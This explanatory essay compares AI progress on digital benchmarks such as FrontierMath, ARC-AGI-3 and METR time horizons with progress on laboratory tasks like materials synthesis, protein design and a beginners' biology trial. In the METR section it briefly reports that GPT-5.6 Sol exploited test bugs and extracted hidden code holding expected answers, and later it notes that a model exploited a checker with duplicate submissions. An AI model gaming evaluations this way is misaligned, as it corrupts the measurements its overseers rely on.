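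The company said in August that it was trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026), published in late October, still described the recipe only as plausible enough for a laboratory attempt. A single success or failure would be little evidence about the other materials. It would be more useful to try a random sample of the benchmark's recipes, including some that the grader rejected, to see how good the grader is. Each attempt takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so trying all 500 once would probably cost more than $100,000.

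### A trial with 153 beginners

Discovered Materials had specialists to judge the recipes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of language models as an aid to people who had never worked in a laboratory. Its purpose was to find out whether the models help beginners acquire biological skills that could be misused, but it is also the best available evidence on whether the models' advice works in the laboratory.

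The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five biology tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to procedures that took many days. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

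The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

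Other measures looked better for the models. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that combined the results from all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The team did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but a large one is unlikely for these models and users.

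The beginners probably struggled in part because they lacked the manual skill to carry out correct advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and video shows movements that are hard to put into words. But the models also made mistakes. One task required participants to analyse DNA sequences and order the right ingredients, and the models often got both wrong. People with language models sent in their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the correct materials. Beginners had little chance of noticing the models' errors, though an experienced biologist might have.

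Between the second week and the eighth, participants with language models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and better models could fix the errors with sequences and ingredients. They might help less with the manual skills. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the difficulty came from each, provided that it used easier tasks or more people so that more than a handful finished.

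### The enzyme system that Claude found

The most prominent positive claim of 2026 is in biology, and in this case experts did the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's structure resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

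People at Anthropic asked Claude to search a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they also told it to look for unfamiliar genes right next to the gene for the enzyme. About 950 agents, all running the model Claude Mythos 5, worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports, and narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for this.

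One agent was reading the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these genes, directly as a string of letters, when it noticed a short sequence recurring at regular intervals. Its instructions did not mention repeats. The agent counted them, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for people to review. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew about the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the claimed discovery is the repeats and an additional protein of unknown function.

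Human scientists carried out all the experiments. Together with further analysis, these showed that the cell copies the repeats into short RNA molecules. CRISPR does something similar and uses the short RNAs to guide an enzyme to a particular place in the DNA. The team has not yet shown that ART's enzyme is active, so it is unknown whether ART works the same way. ART has none of the genes for the cutting proteins that usually accompany CRISPR, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

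Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way to edit genes, with possible uses in gene therapy. The experiments so far do not support a stronger claim. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

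Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed that the discovery was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his group had been studying the same system and sharing its work with Claude. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says the AI found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of papers on the enzymes to his private Claude account.

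Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have proof that Anthropic trained Claude on such conversations. He told CNN he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggests.

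Some evidence supports this view. People who knew that neighbouring genes are often informative told the agents to look at them, which led the agents to the part of the DNA where the repeats were. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Still, nobody had told the agents to look for repeats, and noticing them was the important step. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts would be a good test of whether his work had leaked into the result.

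If Mestre is right and the two groups worked independently, the pattern is more likely to be real because both found it, but finding it is less of an achievement for Claude. The case would be evidence that a model can find in 21 hours of searching what took specialists much longer. That speed would be impressive, but it would not be evidence that models find things specialists would miss. A team at Stanford had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, so other researchers were close to the finding.

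### Known answers and fast experiments

The same issue came up a year and a half earlier with Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2025 Google reported a test with microbiologists at Imperial College London, who asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. The researchers already had the answer from years of experiments but had not published it. The pieces of DNA build their own shells and borrow tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. People had chosen the question and done all the experiments. An earlier paper from the same group had also described the borrowing of tails, so the system started with a large part of the answer.

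This kind of test is close to a blind prediction, and researchers can check the model's answer without waiting because the experimental result already exists. Its weakness is that the researchers know the question has a good answer, which they do not know when they start a new project. In another of Google's tests, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia. Specialists chose which ones to try, and some inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though many drugs that do this never help a patient.

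OpenAI has mostly chosen problems in which a laboratory can try thousands of variations. In February 2026, OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them over six rounds, and the model used each round's results to plan the next. The cost of making the protein fell by about 40%. People set the goal and prepared and loaded the ingredients. The result applies to a single, easily measured protein. The Chan–Lam project with Molecule.one had a similar design.

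Anthropic's and OpenAI's work towards new medicines follows the same pattern. Their models designed protein binders that are quick to make and test, and in October Anthropic described another set, aimed at scorpion toxins. In all of these projects, the model could be wrong most of the time and still succeed, because laboratory tests identified the proposals that worked. Most of GPT-6.2's new binders failed, for example. This approach would not work for a film recipe that costs hundreds of dollars to try, or for a procedure that takes a beginner several weeks.

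### Planning and execution

Results like these are usually taken to show that AI can plan experiments but can't carry them out without people or robots. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let its agents operate laboratory equipment safely.

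Being able to handle equipment would not have helped with the film recipes, though, because the grader rejected almost all of them on paper. The wrong ingredients in the beginners' trial were also planning mistakes. A good plan depends on knowing what tends to go wrong, such as which by-product forms first or which step needs careful handling, and much of that knowledge comes from having done similar experiments. Models that have read about a technique but never seen it fail are likely to leave such details out. Ginkgo's laboratory gave GPT-5 some of this experience by returning every result, including the bad ones.

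Experiments on a new question are harder to speed up in this way. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and genomics at King's College London, said of the ART finding that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". Claude's agents found the pattern in less than a day. Anthropic's biologists now have to test the enzyme in the laboratory to learn what it does, and they do not yet know which experiment will show this.

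## How does this progress compare with progress on digital benchmarks?

Two months after the ART announcement, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it only a day later. They also certified that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis, because the checkers would accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement too.

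The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his own command of the mathematics. In September, OpenAI claimed a proof of another of the institute's prize problems, on the equations of fluid motion. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that mathematicians thought that proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it by late November.

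Benchmarks give a rate of progress that one theorem, however famous, cannot, because researchers can run the same kind of test on each new model.

### Three digital series

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have caused some of the early failures. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the early model deserved credit for all of them, it would have scored under 50%.

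ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models. The organisers warn that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

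METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It mostly uses tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first so that METR knows how long they take, and METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The chance that a model succeeds is roughly

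1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a typical β of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added longer, more open-ended tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks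 that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures are less exact than they look. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because the model had exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth less impressive but gives little reason to discount recent growth, since the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

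Digital progress may also be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI helped. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

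### From exam questions to research

Written science questions fall between the digital and physical tasks because they are about molecules and materials, but a computer can mark the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-5 scored 86% in 2025. On ChemBench, which has more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models beat human chemists on average but struggled with some basic tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

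Scores drop when the questions come from research projects. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,125 such questions. Specialists chose projects they cared about, broke them into typical tasks and wrote or collected questions on each. The best scores were 60% in chemistry and physics, 71% in biology and 75% in materials. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis questions but only 23% when it had to work out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a measurement chemists use to identify what they have made.

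Song and colleagues also gave models eight whole projects, in which the model made a proposal, received a calculated result and tried again. Performance on the questions did not always match performance on the projects. The models were poor at questions about certain metal-containing molecules, yet three of them found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. In retrosynthesis, the models answered single-step questions well but often wrote impossible molecules into longer routes, and the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

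Other tests in the AI Index show an even larger drop. The best models scored about 17% on BixBench, which uses real analyses of biological data, and under 20% on reproducing whole astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a test of research tasks, the best agent scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs. None of these tests requires a laboratory, so some of the difficulty of research doesn't come from lab work.

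Most of these scores are from 2025 models, and low scores can quickly become out of date, as they did on FrontierMath. Song and colleagues saw signs of a plateau, because giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly helped outside chemistry and GPT-5 was only slightly better than its predecessor, o3. But GPT-5 Pro, which costs about twelve times as much to run, correctly answered nine of the hardest questions that every other model got wrong. Their finding on long synthesis routes is also dated. GPT-5.5, working with software that checked its steps, later found complete routes for most of Li and colleagues' patent targets, although that was a different benchmark.

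Newer models still show the drop. Gemini 3.8 Flash was only about half as accurate on patent reactions from 2025 as on the older benchmark, even when it could consult similar reactions. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement as well as a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

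### The scores side by side

In the table, the physical-science rows begin with the shape of a single protein. A dash means that the row has only one score.

| Task | Verifier | Earlier score | Latest score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Computer | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | Computer | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 months |
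| Software tasks (METR's time horizon) | Mostly automatic tests | 2 h 17 min | About a working week | 13 months |
| Written science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Answer key | – | 86% (2025) | – |
| Questions from research projects | Answer key | – | 60–75%, depending on the field (2025) | – |
| Shape of a single protein (CASP) | Measured structure | Above 90 out of 100 (2020) | Almost the same (2024) | 4 years |
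| How tightly small molecules bind (CASP) | Measured binding | – | 0.42, where 1 is perfect (2024) | – |
| New protein binders designed by Claude | Binding sensor | – | 27% (2026) | – |
| Recipes for known compounds (A-Lab) | X-ray diffraction | – | 36 of 57 (2023) | – |
| Ordered compounds from prediction databases | X-ray diffraction | – | 8 of 34 (2026) | – |
| Recipes for new chip materials (Material Discovery Bench) | Grader, on paper | – | 1 of more than 500 (2026) | – |

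The digital scores rose enormously in little more than a year. The physical scores range from excellent to very poor, but most cannot show a trend. The A-Lab had a higher success rate in 2023, but it made compounds that chemists already knew, so its rate does not mean that AI has since got worse at making materials. Binder design has improved, but the early and recent projects had different targets and methods.

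### Time horizons in other fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to put different fields on one scale. It took existing benchmarks with public scores and estimated how long their tasks take people. Where a benchmark published only an overall percentage, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage. When METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

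In software, mathematics contests and written science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but they were growing at a similar rate. Clumsy tools may have been part of the problem. In one benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks.

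Driving was the exception. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used a different method based on the time between failures, which was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold, if the trend lasted that long.

Slow progress in driving is weak evidence that progress in laboratories will be slow, even though driving is the only field in the comparison in which a machine has to act on the physical world. The evidence comes from one company's product, and a self-driving car has to be extremely reliable, whereas a chemist can accept a method that fails most of the time if each attempt is cheap. METR had no laboratory benchmark, and timing chemists would not be enough to fill that gap. If a sample needs a week in a furnace, the wait is the same for a person or a robot, and it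 is not clear that it makes the task harder for an AI.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that its choice of benchmarks might explain this. Researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where models are likely to improve soon. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on similar ones.

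### Why the comparison is unfair

The scores have different ceilings. A mathematics benchmark can reach 100% once its errors are corrected. Experimental error probably keeps CASP's score for single proteins below that, so four years without a rise in that score are poor evidence that AI stopped improving. A time horizon has no maximum, although METR has a limited set of tasks for measuring it. A full score also does not mean that a field is finished, since mathematicians still have open problems after FrontierMath Tier 4 and biologists still have difficult proteins after CASP.

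The elapsed times depend heavily on the starting date. FrontierMath's 14 months are counted from the benchmark's publication, when developers had already spent years improving their models at mathematics. Predicting single-protein structures took 26 years if counted from the start of CASP in 1994, or two years if counted from the first AlphaFold's success in 2018.

The types of model also differ, because the digital rows track general-purpose models, while the most impressive physical result came from a specialised one. AlphaFold 2 excelled at predicting protein structures in 2020, before the surge in language models and almost six years before a model nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4. The comparison therefore doesn't show that digital tasks simply come first if it includes specialised models. Physical progress looks much worse without them, because general-purpose models still predict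 protein structures poorly on their own.

Physical tests are also small and rarely repeated. Eight successes in 34 attempts is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 40%, even if we treat the 34 compounds as a random sample. If another group used a better model and made 14 of 34, the difference could still easily be due to chance. FrontierMath Tier 4 also has only 43 problems in its corrected version, but a rise from 5% to 97.6% is too large to be due to chance, and researchers can give the test to every new model. METR's full evaluation has about 1,000 runs and typically takes one or two weeks.

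The digital tasks in these benchmarks are mostly tidy. METR gives its models self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on research work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and that the gap is growing. He has little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures. Even so, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the tidiest digital tasks and messy laboratory work to the difficulty of working with physical materials. It would be fairer to compare laboratory work with open-ended digital research, where models also do much worse than on tidy tasks.

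### Differences that survive

Most of these objections do not apply to the gap between passing a computer's check and passing a physical one. Every compound that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make had done well in the databases' calculations, yet most did not form as predicted. Even the top of the confidence interval for their success rate, 40%, is far below what the calculations would suggest if stability were enough for a compound to form. Both checks cover the same compounds, so the comparison does not depend on the choice of benchmark or the date from which progress is measured.

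Material Discovery Bench allows a similar comparison for general-purpose models, which did far better in its simulations than at writing recipes. Both results used the same models and materials on the same date, but the evidence is weaker than Di Gianluca and colleagues' because a grader judged the written recipes without lab tests.

Progress on digital tasks has also been broader. General-purpose models improved at software, mathematics and written science together, and METR found that the rates were fairly similar. AlphaFold's methods greatly improved predictions for single proteins and then for complexes, but they helped much less with antibodies and made no clear difference for RNA. A breakthrough on one physical-science task is therefore weaker evidence of progress on another than a breakthrough in mathematics is of progress in programming.

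The claim that AI improves more slowly at physical-science tasks in general is much less well supported. Protein structure prediction improved very fast, and binder design has improved greatly. Attempts at making materials have so far used different targets and definitions of success, so there is no growth rate to compare with METR's 3.6 months. Measuring one would require new targets every year or two and an agreed standard for success, as CASP has had for protein structures since 1994.

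## Why are experiments harder for AI to learn from than code or mathematics?

AI results that pass a computer's check may fail a physical one for several reasons. Experiments are slow and expensive, records of past experiments are often small and one-sided, and the simulations that could replace experiments contain errors. Results can also depend on details that nobody recorded, and some laboratory skills are hard to put into words. Any good explanation has to account for protein structure prediction, which AI has done better at than any other physical-science task, even though measuring a protein's shape is slow and expensive.

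### Practising on answers that a computer can check

According to *Mat-Pref* (2026), the rapid progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. One common version gives attempt i the credit

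A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of r across all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing.

A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's main difficulty as exploring a very large space of answers where rewards are rare. In Material Discovery Bench, only one of the more than 500 recipes the models wrote was plausible. At that rate, about 1.6% of groups of eight recipes would contain a plausible one (1 − 0.998⁸), even if the check were instant and free.

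*Sandman* (2026) describes how models are trained to program. The model gets a description of a bug and works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the program. When the model stops, the trainer applies its changes to a fresh copy, runs a set of tests, and uses the results as the reward.

### Feedback per day

*SWE-MILE* (2026) timed this process over 9,600 attempts. On average, the model spent 327 seconds generating its attempt and about 50 seconds running commands, and the final tests took 9 seconds. At about 385 seconds per attempt, one sandbox can handle about 224 attempts a day. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used 128 sandboxes at once, which at the same speed would handle about 29,000 a day. Together AI rents out sandboxes for $0.03 an hour, or about a third of a cent per attempt, not counting the cost of running the model.

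For DFT, the best figures on computing time come from two collections of calculations that Meta led. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations on molecules. Berkeley Lab, which co-led the project, says they took six billion processor-hours, or about 43 hours per calculation on a single core. The crystals in an earlier collection, OMat24, were smaller, and the method required less computation. A Berkeley Lab presentation appears to give a total of about 400 million core-hours for that collection's 118 million calculations, or about 3.4 core-hours each.

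Discovered Materials says that a thin-film experiment takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. The table assumes that each experiment takes four hours and costs $200, that the equipment runs day and night, and that DFT costs 3 cents per core-hour.

| Check | Equipment | Results per day | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests | 128 sandboxes | About 29,000 | $0.003 |
| DFT on a small crystal | 1,000 processor cores | About 7,000 | $0.10 |
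| DFT on a larger molecule | 1,000 processor cores | About 560 | $1.30 |
| Thin film | 1 deposition chamber | 6 | $200 |

The DFT rows cover a single fixed arrangement of atoms. Finding where the atoms of a new crystal settle takes many such calculations, so the real number of crystals per day is lower.

Making 9,600 films in one chamber would take 1,600 days and cost about $1.9 million. With 128 chambers, the work would take 75 rounds of four hours, or less than two weeks. The speed of feedback for thin films therefore depends largely on how much equipment a laboratory can buy and run. But extra equipment does not shorten a single experiment. If each attempt needed a week in a furnace, 75 rounds would take 75 weeks however many furnaces there were. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that an attempt to synthesise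 a material can take months, whereas a proof checker responds within seconds and shows where the argument went wrong.

In programming, a faster check would hardly help, because checking takes much less time than the attempt itself. In *Dockerless* (2026), attempts took 2,308 seconds on average, and checking them added only 41 to 180 seconds. Tests are quick enough that *SWE-MILE* ran them about four extra times during each attempt to give the model credit for partial progress. By contrast, a chemist who seals powders in a quartz tube usually finds out only at the end whether the mixture reacted as intended.

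The difficulty of checking results fits the contrast between protein binders, which laboratories can test by the hundred, and film recipes. It fits poorly with single-protein structures, which take months to years to measure. AlphaFold 2 could learn from structures that biologists had already measured and published. Slow experiments mainly limit a model when it needs results that nobody has yet.

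### What past records contain

Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971, and it passed 250,000 entries in February 2026, according to RCSB PDB (2026), the American organisation that helps run it. RCSB PDB estimates that repeating the work would cost more than $23 billion, or roughly $92,000 per entry. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gave an older estimate of about $70,000 per structure.

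| Collection | Records | What a record contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 250,000 | Measured structure | More than $23 billion to repeat |
| Inorganic Crystal Structure Database | About 200,000 | Known crystal structure | – |
| Patent reactions used by Sun and colleagues | 2.7 million | Reaction that gave a product | – |
| OMat24 | 118 million | DFT calculation on a crystal | About 400 million core-hours |
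| OMol25 | More than 140 million | DFT calculation on a molecule | 6 billion core-hours |

(A dash means there is no cost estimate. Chemists produced those records in the course of other work.) At 3 cents per core-hour, OMol25 would have cost about $180 million. It has more than 500 times as many records as the Protein Data Bank, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Simulation is therefore a very attractive source of training data.

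AI's success at a task depends more on whether the records contain the relevant information than on how many there are. The crystal database is almost as large as the protein one, and the collection of reactions is more than ten times larger, so size does not explain which tasks AI does well. Models learn to plan syntheses from patent reactions but cannot reliably predict yields from similar records, which contain few failures. For RNA, the problem is more simply a lack of data. In July 2025 the archive had 205,316 entries for proteins alone and 4,719 for nucleic acids (RNA and DNA) alone.

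Unpublished failures can be useful training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on failed syntheses from laboratory records predicted conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. Because the comparison was with chemists rather than with a model trained only on successes, it does not show how much the failures contributed. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) takes a similar approach to living systems, where every new training example requires an experiment. It trains a model on experiments that laboratories had already recorded for other purposes.

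### How a search selects a simulator's errors

Developers can avoid waiting for experiments by rewarding something a computer can check, but the rewards in these three papers don't depend on whether a new reaction works. *Mat-Pref* uses DFT values to grade 10,837 multiple-choice questions about swapping ions in crystals. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) rewards molecules for passing software tests, such as a score for how drug-like they are. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) rewards a model for reproducing a procedure's recorded steps in order, and counts an equivalent step with a different name as wrong.

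Even a small error rate in such a check can cause trouble in a large search. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognises 92.3% of the stable crystals in the Matbench Discovery test and wrongly passes 1.3% of the unstable ones. If a filter with those error rates were used on a million candidates, nearly all of them unstable, it would wrongly pass about 13,000.

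| Share of candidates that are stable | Stable ones passed | Unstable ones passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 138,450 | 11,050 | 7% |
| 1% | 9,230 | 12,870 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 923 | 12,987 | 93% |

The test set is close to the top row, since the model's scores imply that about 15% of the crystals in it are stable. A search for something much rarer would be close to the bottom row, where nearly everything that passes the filter is a mistake. The filter is equally accurate there, but there are so many bad candidates that the small fraction it wrongly passes outnumbers the good ones.

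Picking the candidate with the highest score causes a related problem. Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the simulator adds an independent error that is just as large. The expected true quality of a candidate that scores S points above average is then

S × 10² / (10² + 10²) = S/2.

The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 46 points above average, and half of that will be error. The best of a million will score about 69 points above average, of which only about 34 will be real. The larger search still finds a better candidate, but the laboratory result will fall further short of the score. If the simulator sometimes makes enormous errors, a larger search can find little besides more of those errors. Training a model against the score can make this worse, because the model learns to produce candidates that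 the simulator scores too highly. Fable 5's 58 duplicate submissions show that models already exploit weaknesses in a checker.

DFT's errors are large enough to matter. Barroso-Luque and colleagues calculated formation energies for 423 known compounds with two slightly different sets of DFT settings, and the results differed by 13.5 meV per atom on average, and by more than 50 meV per atom for some magnetic compounds. Their learned model's average error on the benchmark was 18 meV, not much larger than the average difference between the two sets. The training data also leave out surfaces and defects, so a model cannot learn from them how a real film or powder differs from a perfect crystal.

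Errors in simulation help explain why so many materials that databases list as stable did not form. Simulations of protein folding were also poor, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded by learning from measured structures instead. Researchers who design binding proteins also rely on imperfect predictors, but they can screen out most of the mistakes with cheap laboratory tests.

### Noise and missing details

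Repeating an experiment may give a different result, whereas running the same code twice usually gives the same answer. Suppose two recipes produce films with average thermal conductivities of 20 and 21 watts per metre per kelvin, and repeated runs of either recipe have a standard deviation of 2. With n films from each recipe, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/n), so the true difference is twice the standard error when n is 32. Making those 64 films at six a day and $200 each would take almost 11 days and cost $12,800.

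Repeating an experiment does not help if the records leave out the cause of the variation. Bisht and colleagues point out that some ingredients behave differently depending on the supplier, and that some conductivity measurements of solid electrolytes reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. A model trained on such records may attribute the difference to the composition. Even complete records can be hard to combine. Channing and Ghosh cite an effort to reconcile nine files from a cancer-imaging archive, which took 329.5 hours and yielded only 41 fields shared by three or more files.

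Experimental results also need interpretation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the A-Lab team revised its claims about novelty and synthesis in January 2026, more than two years after announcing its compounds. A model trained on the original results would have learned from some wrong answers. Mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath have also contained errors, but correcting them does not require another experiment.

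Missing details explain the difficulty much better for inorganic materials than for proteins, since laboratories make nearly all proteins by the same general procedure. Random noise matters less when effects are large. Two measurements of the competition's winning RBX1 binder differed by almost a factor of two, but a binder that attached a hundred times more weakly would still have been easy to tell apart from it.

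### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. Bisht and colleagues, following the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, give the example of an experienced researcher who recognises that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result looks too clean, but cannot completely explain how. Other knowledge is easier to express but rarely appears in papers, such as which published protocols need an extra adjustment. Training an AI on more papers will not teach it either kind if the papers leave it out.

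Handling equipment is another such skill. *LabEvolver* (2026) tests AI-controlled robots on pouring a set amount of liquid and on adjusting the acidity and electrical conductivity of a solution. Testing robots on such basic laboratory jobs suggests that they cannot yet be assumed to do them reliably.

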